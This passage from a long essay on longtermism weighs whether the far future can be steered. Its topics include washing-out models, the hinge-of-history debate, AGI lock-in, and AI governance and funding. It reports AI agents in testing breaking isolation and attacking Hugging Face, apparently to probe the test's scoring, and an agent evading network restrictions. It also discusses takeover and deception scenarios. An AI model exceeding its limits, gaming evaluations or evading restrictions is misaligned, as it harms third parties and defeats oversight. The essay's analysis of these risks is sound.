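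He names three things that make such cases rare. One is rapid diminution, in which the probability of a large effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows. Suppose a plan has a 1 in 100 chance of helping 100 people, so it helps one person in expectation. If helping ten times as many people is always ten times less likely, each tenfold increase adds another person to the expected total. If it is always 100 times less likely, the total never exceeds 1.12 people, however large the possible benefits.

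Thorstad thinks most actions are of the second sort because so few effects last. His evidence includes the persistence studies, criticisms of them, and changes that seemed certain to last but didn't. For example, Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A patron in 1750 who wanted France to build the first spinning machines would also have struggled to make a lasting difference, because each further step towards one needed another piece of luck.

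Washing out, in Thorstad's sense, means that possible good effects and possible bad effects largely cancel when we calculate expected value. (Other writers use the same phrase for effects that fade.) He starts from equal odds for good and bad outcomes of each size, and argues that weak evidence should move people only slightly from there. One simple model multiplies any forecast by the following weight:

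weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the forecast's error / variance of the prior beliefs)

One should expect half the forecast effect if the two variances are equal, and a tenth of it if the error variance is nine times the other.

Duncan Webb's *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (2021) models forecasts that become noisier the further ahead they look. If the noise grows quickly enough, even an intervention that appears to do good forever can have a finite expected value. Suppose, for illustration, that the variance of the forecast error equals the variance of the prior at 100 years, so that a benefit predicted for that year counts at half weight. If the error variance grows with the square of time, an endless stream of benefits is worth only about 157 years of benefits at full weight. If it grows in proportion to time, the total grows without limit, but reaches only about 920 years' worth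 after a million years. The rate at which forecasts get worse can therefore determine whether a long-term intervention is better than a short-term one, even if its effects never fade.

The planner of 1750 had few ways to improve on even odds. Bringing cotton spinning forward would have made clothing cheaper sooner, but also increased demand for cotton grown by enslaved people, and nobody could have forecast whether the net effect in 2000 would be good or bad. Philosophers who take cluelessness seriously would deny that such ignorance justifies equal odds. *On the prospects of longtermism* challenges the cancellation on different grounds, arguing that harming people is easier than benefiting them, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad. If this is right, q for an uninformed push is below 0.5, and the planner should expect to do harm.

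Thorstad's third limit is option unawareness, meaning that people can choose only among options they have thought of. He gives the example of a charity that prevents blindness in children. There may be 17 children whose treatment on particular days would greatly improve the course of history, but no donor could identify them. A donor choosing among half a dozen known charities is much less likely to have an option with huge long-run benefits than someone who could examine every possible use of the money.

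Vaccination is an example from the planner's time. In 1750 anyone could in principle have protected people from smallpox by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease, but Edward Jenner didn't test the idea until 1796. A planner who had thought of it could have saved many lives with little risk of making the long-run future worse. Comparing familiar charities, however carefully, would not have revealed it. Acting on the idea in 1750 would also have brought forward by about 46 years a discovery that people made anyway, and it would not have steered industry.

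The asteroid survey largely avoids all three problems. Extinction is permanent, or nearly so, astronomers are good at predicting orbits, and Congress already had a workable plan. Thorstad doubts that most other efforts to prevent extinction have these advantages. If the risks are high, humanity may survive one catastrophe only to die in the next. If they are low, it is hard to find a catastrophe that is about to happen and prevent it.

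### The washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Eric Schwitzgebel claims that nobody can justifiably believe that any action now available will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that if the universe lasts forever, every action may have infinitely many good and bad effects. Their sum is undefined, and even a small chance of such a universe makes an action's expected value undefined. Like general cluelessness, this problem applies to malaria charities as much as to work on the far future.

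Schwitzgebel's argument from cluelessness uses deliberately outrageous examples. In one, a nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity but frightens any survivors into greater caution, cutting the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent per century. The war would raise humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent. He thinks people can invent such stories for almost any policy and have no good way to judge them when the timescale is a billion years.

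The argument most relevant to r is Schwitzgebel's, which models influence as a chain of events that may break at any point. If the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking each century, the chance that it lasts a billion years is less than 1 in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel also considers a more generous case, in which humanity has a 1 per cent chance of becoming very safe and settling on good values within 10,000 years. Even if this happens, and the chance of failure afterwards is 1 per cent per million years, the chance of lasting the remaining billion years is about 0.004 per cent.

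The best reply is that these figures assume a constant chance of breakage, and even slight doubt about that assumption makes the chain's chance of lasting much larger. Someone who is 99.9 per cent sure that the chance of breakage will stay at 50 per cent per century, but thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it will soon fall almost to zero, should give the chain nearly a 0.1 per cent chance of lasting. Schwitzgebel made a related argument in an earlier blog post, which *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) quotes and rejects. He wrote that humanity can't survive a risk of 1 in 100 per century for a million years. His arithmetic is right, since the chance of surviving is about 2 in 10⁴⁴, but his argument also assumes that the risk never falls.

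Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that the rate of change could fall. Civilisation might settle into one state, like a roulette ball that moves unpredictably and then lands in one slot. Rulers have always died and have never been able to fix the values of the next generation, but new technology could remove both limits. Once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover, inventions will also stop disrupting their plans. The effects the paper describes closely match Garfinkel's idea of leverage, but they must also last for a large part of civilisation's lifetime.

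This reply does little to help the planner of 1750, because the long-run outcome stayed unsettled for at least another 250 years. The reply also makes extinction look less special. Forethought guesses that if people died out but most other mammals survived, there is a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and if none did, about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of space. Preventing human extinction might therefore be worth about 75 per cent less than it seems.

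A longtermist can also disregard the billion-year future without giving up much else. In Tarsney's growth model with r at 1 in 100,000 a year, 99 per cent of the research grant's expected value arrives within about a million years. Schwitzgebel himself accepts that some actions may have predictable effects over a thousand years, and on that basis he supports much of what longtermists recommend.

### Why nobody has measured r

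The quantity that matters most in these models is r, but they include no method for estimating it, and history provides only a loose upper bound. By a standard statistical rule, if something has lasted n years without failing, the highest constant failure rate consistent with its survival at the 95 per cent level is about 3/n. The United States Constitution has operated since 1789, so its rate could be as high as about 1.3 per cent a year. Showing that a rate was below Tarsney's 0.000135 would take some 22,000 years without a failure, about four times as long as people have been writing.

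Researchers could pool data on many institutions over shorter periods, but they would find plenty of failures, and the average would cover institutions very different from the one a planner had in mind. The records would also not show which changes would have happened anyway.

The evidence on extinction is slightly better. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years, so the same rule suggests that natural dangers such as volcanoes and asteroids destroy species like ours at a rate below about 0.0015 per cent a year. If nothing else could nullify the benefit, that would be low enough for the pandemic research to be the better choice in Tarsney's growth model, but over 1,000 times too high to guarantee this if people stay in the solar system. The estimate is also somewhat biased, because if humans had died out, nobody would be here to make it. It also excludes the risk from nuclear weapons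 and engineered pathogens, which people have had for less than a century.

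## Whether advanced AI is easier to steer than industry was

The comparison with 1750 counts against working on AI only if AI resembles farming and industry in the ways that made them hard to steer. Many longtermists think it doesn't, because they expect the next few decades to determine more of the future than any earlier period did. Hanson asked people who believe this for concrete reasons, and there are now several.

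### Whether the present is unusually influential

Derek Parfit, a philosopher whose work on future generations influenced many longtermists, wrote in 2011 that we live during "the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, tries to make this claim precise enough to assess. He measures a time's influence by how much good people at that time could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly instead of investing them. The hinge claim is then that, of the astronomical number of people who will ever live, we are among the most influential.

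Two views of the future make the claim attractive. In one, humanity is passing through a dangerous period, because people can build weapons that might kill everyone but have not yet learned to control them or settled other planets. In the other, somebody will soon invent a technology, probably AI, that lets people make their values last indefinitely.

MacAskill starts by arguing that the claim that we are among the most influential people in history is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a randomly chosen person has a 1 in 100 million chance of being among the million most influential. He also calls the claim fishy, because we should suspect reasoning that puts us at the centre of history, just as we would suspect that a pack of cards dealt in perfect order had not been shuffled. People have made this mistake before, as when the Chinese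 statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability. To raise 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the evidence would have to be about 10 million times likelier if the claim were true than if it were false. MacAskill notes that this ratio is typically about 3 for a randomised trial with a conventionally significant result. The arguments about AI are informal and few outside critics have examined them closely, so he doubts that they provide so much stronger evidence than a trial does. He has since called the version of this argument in his 2019 post very poorly stated, and refers readers to the later paper.

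Mogensen replies in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that the tiny starting probability comes from assuming that humanity survives and spreads, which people who worry about extinction don't assume. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. Evidence would then need to favour the claim by a factor of about 8,600 to make it 10 per cent likely, which is demanding but far less than 10 million.

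This reply mainly helps longtermists who want to prevent extinction, because nearly all of the added probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. For those who hope to set the values of a civilisation that lasts for trillions of lives, the starting probability is still about as low as MacAskill says.

Mogensen also uses the method against MacAskill, who thinks that people today have more influence than any earlier generation. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. MacAskill still holds his view because of what people have learned since 1600. If ordinary historical knowledge can overcome odds that low, then low starting odds are a reason to be suspicious of a claim, but it is still worth examining the evidence for it.

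MacAskill himself finds one argument for the hinge claim fairly strong. The world economy grows by about 3.5 per cent a year. Even at 2 per cent, after 10,000 years it would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore be a short phase, and during it people invent important things faster than at other times. Anyone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in such a phase should think there is at least that chance that it falls within the 10,000 years around us. But this argument doesn't favour our century over the next few, and MacAskill points out that rapid change also makes long-term plans harder to carry out.

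Most of this dispute leaves the tractability objection intact. People can do lasting good without belonging to the most influential generation, and MacAskill ranks generations mainly to decide whether altruists should spend or save their money. Unusual growth is also little evidence of which direction is good. Garfinkel couldn't say what the Englishman of 1780 should have done, even though that man lived at the start of the fastest growth in history up to that time.

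### Garfinkel's three routes

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel looked for specific ways AI could do lasting harm or good, one of which was instability. Countries will compete for the military and economic benefits of AI, and the balance of power between them may shift. New weapons could favour attackers or make accidental escalation easier, and governments may misread one another while the technology changes quickly.

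Garfinkel thought these dangers deserved much more research, but he had two doubts. Nobody knew whether AI would be destabilising overall, and he wasn't sure that even a mid-sized war by historical standards, however terrible, would matter on a longtermist's timescale. Governments have since begun to take the danger of misreading more seriously. In September 2026 the United States announced that it and China would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel might prevent a war, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel's second doubt. To change the distant future, a war would have to come close to ending civilisation, or decide which country was ahead when lasting control became possible.

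Lasting control would come through lock-in, where a decision becomes very hard to reverse. Garfinkel cited the United States constitution and the outcome of the Second World War as decisions with long effects, but said such cases were rare. He thought it fairly unlikely that anyone would soon make a truly irreversible decision about AI, even if progress was quick. Much of the later argument for AI's special importance is an attempt to answer him on this point.

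The remaining route is accidents. In the standard story, one system suddenly becomes far more capable than any person or other machine. Its designers give it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to achieve that. Garfinkel had trouble connecting this story to real research. Most of the writing about it predated the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Developers now usually give a system feedback while it learns, instead of building a highly capable system and then giving it a goal. They can also train machines to do things that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognising faces, so he didn't see why human preferences should be uniquely hard to teach.

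Garfinkel developed this argument in the 2020 question-and-answer thread. If someone trained a cleaning robot only to minimise dust, he expected the mistake to become obvious before the robot learned to open doors, let alone take over the world. For an accidental catastrophe, training methods that look promising would have to produce murderous systems, and developers would have to miss the problem until it was too late. He expected small or failed acts of deception to come first and serve as a warning.

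Developers got a warning of roughly this kind in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

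The episode partly supports Garfinkel's view, because the failure came well before any catastrophe and the company changed its practices afterwards. But the warning came later than he might have hoped. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. People who want to prevent accidents now have real failures to study, and hardly anyone doubts that preventing accidents is good. In the running example, that puts q well above 0.5 for this kind of work, at least in the near term.

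Preventing an AI takeover has less certain value in the distant future than preventing extinction. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill points out that machines that took control from humans would probably go on to build a civilisation. Preventing the takeover is good in the long run only if that civilisation would be worse than ours. He suspects most readers will think it would be, but argues that anyone confident in that comparison can't dismiss every other comparison between futures as hopeless, such as whether American or Chinese dominance would turn out better. A critic can answer that the gap between human and machine values may be much wider than the gap between American and Chinese values, and so easier to judge.

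### Two reasons why AI might be different

Garfinkel's explanation of why nobody could have stopped farming depends on communities being unable to coerce one another or make promises others could trust. His determinism therefore doesn't apply to a world with strong coordination, and he suggests two ways AI might bring about such coordination or make its effects last.

AI might let one political community become much more powerful than all the others, which would end the competition between them. Values and institutions might also drift less in a world run largely by machines. If people eventually leave almost all decisions to machines, a group with unusual control over how those machines work might have enormous influence over the long-run future.

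The chance that one community becomes dominant depends on how fast AI progresses. A reader in the thread suggested that the analogy with farming and industry gets weaker the faster AI arrives, since anyone who shaped a machine more powerful than the rest of the world would have a huge effect. Garfinkel agreed and said that the smoother progress is, the harder it is to imagine how one group could get far ahead, though he didn't know how sudden progress would need to be for that to happen.

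How much a lead in AI matters depends on how fast the systems improve. Suppose that one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the power of AI systems doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as powerful as the rival's, and the lead would hardly matter. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as powerful, and the lead might be decisive.

A sudden change would also give enormous leverage to the few people who ran the leading company or government. An outside altruist would have to influence those people, probably in a hurry, and so might find m smaller in the scenario where the outcome is most open.

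### How machines could hold values steady

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case that AI could stop values from drifting. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means machines that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. The paper defines a feature of the world as locked in if people were notably uncertain before some moment about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, one country's victory could lock in the range of possible futures even if that country later reformed its government many times.

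Finnveden and colleagues ask why institutions have failed to last, and consider foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion, and technological or social changes that favour new values. Much the same forces would have defeated the planner of 1750. To last, an institution would have to preserve a record of its aims, keep acting on them competently and prevent anyone from disrupting it. They argue that AGI would make all of this technically feasible for millions of years or longer.

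MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes how it might work. Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and defer to that AGI in disputes. It stores copies in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Later versions may change as they learn, so officials periodically reload the original and have it check whether the newer ones still have the same aims. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison what he meant instead of leaving the US Supreme Court to interpret him.

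Other technologies could have a similar effect. A ruler who never died could keep the same aims for ever. People could also design the preferences of the machines that will probably make up most of the future population. A dictatorship might then not need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. If distant star systems are easy to defend, the groups that reach them first might keep them indefinitely.

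Rulers wouldn't need all this technology at the start. In what the essay calls lock-in escape velocity, a government secures itself for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. If each period carries a 10 per cent chance of losing power, the government has about a 48 per cent chance of lasting through seven periods, or 1,270 years. If that chance instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. The models with a constant r leave out this possibility, and the history of human governments doesn't rule it out, because none of them could reduce its own risk of failure so reliably.

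The scheme has some large gaps. It depends on training an AGI to hold exactly the intended aims, and the break-in at Hugging Face suggests that developers can't yet do this reliably. If they got the aims slightly wrong, reloading the original would preserve the mistake. The argument also shows only that lock-in may become possible, not that anyone will attempt it and succeed. MacAskill infers that somebody probably would, because people throughout history have tried to hold on to power. His evidence includes Stalin's purges and the crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect that had disappeared from Europe by about 1350.

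MacAskill guesses that this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or a takeover by AI. He was more sceptical in 2020, when he thought later generations would probably have more influence than ours. The two views are in tension but compatible, since two-thirds of the variance would remain for later generations to settle. Still, by 2025 he was putting much more weight on what people do now.

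Lock-in would greatly increase D, but that helps only a planner who knows what to lock in. Suppose, with invented figures, that S is 1,000,000 and q is 0.6. There is a 90 per cent chance that AI arrives gradually, in which case a group has the usual m of 0.001 and its effects last 50 years. There is a 10 per cent chance that one organisation locks in its values for a million years, in which case outsiders have an m of 0.0001. The gradual case then adds 9,000 units to the expected benefit, and lock-in adds 2,000,000. If q is 0.49 in the lock-in case, lock-in instead subtracts 200,000 units, and the plan as a whole would be expected to do harm. So a longtermist who relies on lock-in is relying almost entirely on judging the right direction in a situation nobody has been in before.

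It may be easier to tell what to prevent than what to establish. MacAskill argues that people who fight their way to supreme power are unusually likely to be cruel and that a dictator never has to listen to critics, so preventing a global dictatorship looks good on almost any view of the future. But this argument is hard to combine with Garfinkel's first reason, because stopping any one group from becoming dominant also preserves the competition that made farming so hard to steer.

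MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police machines to obey a shared treaty, then inspect each other's systems to confirm it. This would give them the trustworthy promises that early farming communities lacked, without putting one country in charge. Inspectors would need much better methods for determining an AI system's aims than anyone has now, but developing those methods is at least a definite problem for researchers to work on.

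These essays leave the choice of projects mostly open. A later essay in the series, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, accepts that the case "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are, and describes the actions it lists only as potential ones. A sympathetic response, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, grants that many of the proposals may have no effect but expects them to do good on average. That expectation assumes that q is above 0.5, and a critic would want an argument for that assumption.

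### Two views on which AI offers less leverage

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues that we will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever we decide. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

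Their main evidence is that people often invent the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886 without knowing of the other's work. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a people who had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years but also had irrigation, money, tax officials and a hereditary nobility.

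This is good evidence that inventions arrive, and it fits with the fact that farming began independently many times. It is much weaker evidence about what people do with inventions. Barnett and colleagues mention in passing that the Aztecs and the Spanish had different gods and customs. A longtermist might reasonably think that such differences in values mattered most.

Barnett and colleagues also consider technologies that people have restrained. They call nuclear power an easy case, because other fuels do the same job, and nuclear weapons the proper test, because nothing else can replace them. Many countries built and stockpiled these weapons despite efforts to stop them. But this example supports the other side at least as well, because the spread of nuclear weapons was evidently not inevitable, even if the weapons themselves may have been. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many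 as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, South Africa dismantled the ones it had built, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

Human cloning is harder for them to explain. They reply that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage, so a single generation of restraint is weak evidence against their theory. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because they can count any technology that spreads as confirmation and any that people hold back as not yet useful enough.

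For AI, Barnett and colleagues argue that competition will leave behind companies and countries that insist on keeping people involved. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. This is a strong argument that somebody will automate most work if doing so becomes cheap, but it doesn't show who will own the machines or what laws will govern them. Barnett and colleagues also stand to gain from the conclusion, and they end the essay by inviting engineers to apply for jobs.

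They concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which leaves a good deal to steer. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people can achieve differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Even if both kinds are certain to arrive eventually, the order could matter greatly, for example if a method for inspecting an AI system's aims came before rather than after the systems that most needed inspection. Drago, too, has a business interest, as a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs.

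The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with both Mechanize and Forethought about how AI will unfold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on their joint paper, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow process by which people adopt the products and adapt to them. Progress in language models is invention. A code editor that uses one is a product, and people still have to work out what to do with it. A model's good scores don't show that products built on it are useful, so dramatic advances in the laboratory can coexist with gradual change elsewhere.

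If they are right, AI is more like the steam engine, and the tractability objection still largely holds. There would be no single moment at which a few people could settle the future, but there would be plenty of time to correct harms as they appeared, as Parliament did with factory work. Many people could do some good and have a fair idea of which direction was right. But this would matter little to a longtermist, because the next generation could revise whatever they did.

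*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the conclusion that AI is continuous with past technologies. Effects may be gradual at first and then speed up. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a general outlook that doesn't depend on how one model performs. They found it strange that readers came to accept it because GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, had disappointed them. The view's generality protects it from hasty refutation, but also makes it harder to say what evidence would count against it.

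The break-in at Hugging Face seems to be some evidence that AI agents can do damage before anyone adopts them as a product, since the agents involved were still being tested. Slow diffusion limits how quickly AI changes ordinary work, but it may not limit what a capable system does from inside the company that built it.

### Attempts to steer AI in 2026

In 2026, developers and governments made several public attempts to slow or control AI. These attempts are a modest test of whether competition removes the option of doing so.

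In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A new version without that promise took effect on 24 February 2026, less than three years later. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a clear example of the mechanism that Garfinkel described. A company with unusually strong safety commitments decided that it couldn't keep this one while its rivals carried on, much as a community that wanted to go on foraging couldn't ignore neighbouring farmers.

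OpenAI's conduct later in the year fits the mechanism less well. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. It also shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

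OpenAI held back its model at a time when waiting put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on the 30th. OpenAI would presumably have released its model if competition dictated every decision, so a leading company can hold back for a while, even without a comfortable lead.

A less encouraging explanation is that caution happened to suit OpenAI's interests. An agent that exceeds its limits is a poor product, and OpenAI already faced a Senate inquiry over the first break-in. A two-week pause is also a small sacrifice compared with giving up a technology. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. If it keeps to this commitment for many months while its rivals release better models, that will be much stronger evidence that companies still have a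 choice under competition.

Some of the companies' leaders have tried to change how the companies compete. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment and agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

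Hosting evaluators puts a company at relatively little disadvantage, so companies could do it without waiting for an agreement. Slowing down puts a company at a great disadvantage if rivals don't follow, and none offered to do that unconditionally. The competition mechanism predicts this pattern, but the pattern also shows that the companies' leaders understand their position, which gives them an advantage over the early farmers. An agreement among half a dozen companies is also at least imaginable, whereas the planner of 10,000 BC would have needed one among hundreds of scattered communities.

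On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as a promise to self-police (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is weak because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so its promises aren't credible enough to end a race. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. No Chinese developer signed, and a limit that bound only American companies would leave them under the same pressure from abroad.

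By early October the accord had been in force for about a week. It might still matter if it becomes the basis for a law, much as the voluntary laboratory precautions agreed at Asilomar soon became conditions of federal funding. Anthropic's promise to pause failed, and it is the only one of these commitments old enough to have been tested over years.

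## What to do when the importance is clear and the intervention is not

People who accept that a development matters enormously, and that nobody yet knows how to improve it, may still have money to give away or a career to choose. They have at least six options, and the best one depends on which doubt they find convincing: that the outcome is fixed, that a small group can't change it, that nobody can tell which change is good, or that no change will last.

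| Policy | Doubts it helps with | Doubts it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Study which actions would help | Nobody can tell which change is good | The outcome is fixed; small groups are too weak; changes fade |
| Save money or build a movement | Small groups are too weak | The outcome is fixed; the savings or the movement's values may not last |
| Work only on extinction risks | Changes fade; nobody can tell which outcome is good | Small groups are too weak; nobody can tell which action reduces the risk |
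| Keep options open and develop protections first | The outcome is fixed, if timing still matters; in part, nobody can tell which change is good | Small groups are too weak |
| Support general progress | Small groups are too weak, since small contributions add up | Nobody can tell whether faster progress is good; the lasting gain may be small |
| Turn to near-term work | All four, for people alive now | All four, for the distant future |

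### Studying which actions would help

Greaves and MacAskill consider what would follow if the critic were right that no action now available does more expected good in the far future than bednets do today. They also suppose that, with enough further information, one of those actions very probably would. A society could then fund research into its options, a choice they call a "meta" option. They think this research could easily be worth more than bednets, provided that later governments or donors take notice of the results.

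In the running example, acting now with q at 0.6 is worth 20,000 units. Suppose the group instead spends a tenth of its budget on a study that is equally likely to show that q is 0.9 or 0.3. If q is 0.9, the group spends the rest of the budget on its plan, which makes m 0.0009 and the expected benefit 1,000,000 × 0.0009 × 0.8 × 100, or 72,000 units. If q is 0.3, the group drops the plan and gets nothing. The average is 36,000 units, nearly twice the value of acting at once. If the group could respond to the 0.3 result by pushing the other way, with a q of 0.7, the average would rise to 54,000.

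Research is worth funding only if it might change what the group does. If a study would move q to either 0.65 or 0.55, the group would carry out its plan in both cases, with a tenth less money. To be worth a tenth of the budget, such a study must be able to move q by more than about 12 percentage points in either direction. Research can also be worthwhile when the group has no good plan to start with. At a q of 0.5, acting without a study is worth nothing, but a study equally likely to move q to 0.8 or 0.2 is worth 27,000 units.

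People working on AI governance have tried this policy, at first with little success. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in the field, wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing with other experienced people which "intermediate goals" would make a good outcome more likely. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether faster or slower progress in AI would reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier. He and others had done research to settle such questions, but it wasn't clear that they had made much progress.

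Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, explained in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021) why it was so hard to judge which way to steer AI development. Actions that look important to people with one view of the risks often look harmful to people with another. Those who take what he calls the "caution" view fear that rushed development will produce machines with aims of their own, so they want to slow down and build trust between countries. People who take the "competition" view want to speed up the developers they trust, because they fear that the wrong government or company will develop advanced AI first.

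Which side is right depends partly on how hard it is to make advanced AI do what its designers intend. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that such failures would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5 per cent to above 95 per cent.

These disappointing results might mean that strategy research doesn't work, or that too few people had tried it. Karnofsky argued for the second explanation in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), estimating that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on such questions. He thought good answers could direct billions of dollars. For example, funders could spend heavily on persuading countries to coordinate if AI turned out to be very hard to control, or help careful developers move faster if it turned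 out to be easy. But he thought most people were unsuited to the work, so a larger budget might not have produced many more answers.

Research has sometimes identified a good action in time. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, funded a task force on preventing their spread. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes the task force's report as influential. The report helped win support for the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. But the task force had an easier problem than the planner of 1750, because the weapons already existed and almost everyone agreed that terrorists should not have them.

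In October 2025 Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, said that the situation in AI had reversed since 2021. As Wiblin summarises their interview, there are now many concrete projects with clear goals, for people with all sorts of skills. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports more promising projects than people to work on them. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser lists examples of what he considers concrete progress, including government AI safety institutes, company safety policies and export controls on chips.

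More spending shows that funders have become more confident, but not that they are steering in the right direction. In the same post, Muehlhauser says the evidence on the risks and how to reduce them is unclear. Coefficient Giving says in a call for AI governance proposals that its own staff disagree on many points. It also gave money to OpenAI under its old name, and a commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post, thinks this grant looks fairly terrible in hindsight. If the commenter is right, the field's most experienced funder has paid for work that made things worse.

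Researchers seem to have learned much more about work that looks useful on either view, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, than about whether the whole field should go faster or slower. Some hope to leave part of this research to AI. *Which questions can't we punt?* guesses that the world's capacity for strategic research may be 100 times greater in about five years, though this is very uncertain, and recommends concentrating on questions about the period before then. This makes sense if AI gives trustworthy advice and people put off the big decisions until they have it.

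### Saving money or building a movement

A group that doesn't know what to do now can also try to become more powerful before it acts. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a country could set up a fund with a longtermist mission, which would pay out whenever a good enough opportunity appeared.

The economist Philip Trammell has made the main argument for saving, which he calls patient philanthropy. As Greaves and Tarsney (2023) report it in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, most donors are impatient: they care less about good done later simply because it is later. They therefore spend too quickly from an impartial point of view, and a patient donor can do more good by saving. This can hold even if good opportunities become scarcer as the world gets richer, as long as the fund grows faster than the opportunities shrink.

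The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. Suppose a fund earns 5 per cent a year after inflation and has a 2 per cent chance each year of being seized or misused. If a dollar also buys 2 per cent less good each year, waiting a century multiplies the expected good by about 2.3. If it buys 4 per cent less each year, the expected good falls to less than a third of what the donor could have done at the start. Nobody can forecast these rates that precisely over a century.

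A fund also can't grow faster than the economy forever. If it starts with a millionth of the world's wealth and earns 5 per cent a year while total wealth grows by 2 per cent, it will own 40 per cent of the world's wealth after about 445 years. Governments would presumably tax it or break it up long before then.

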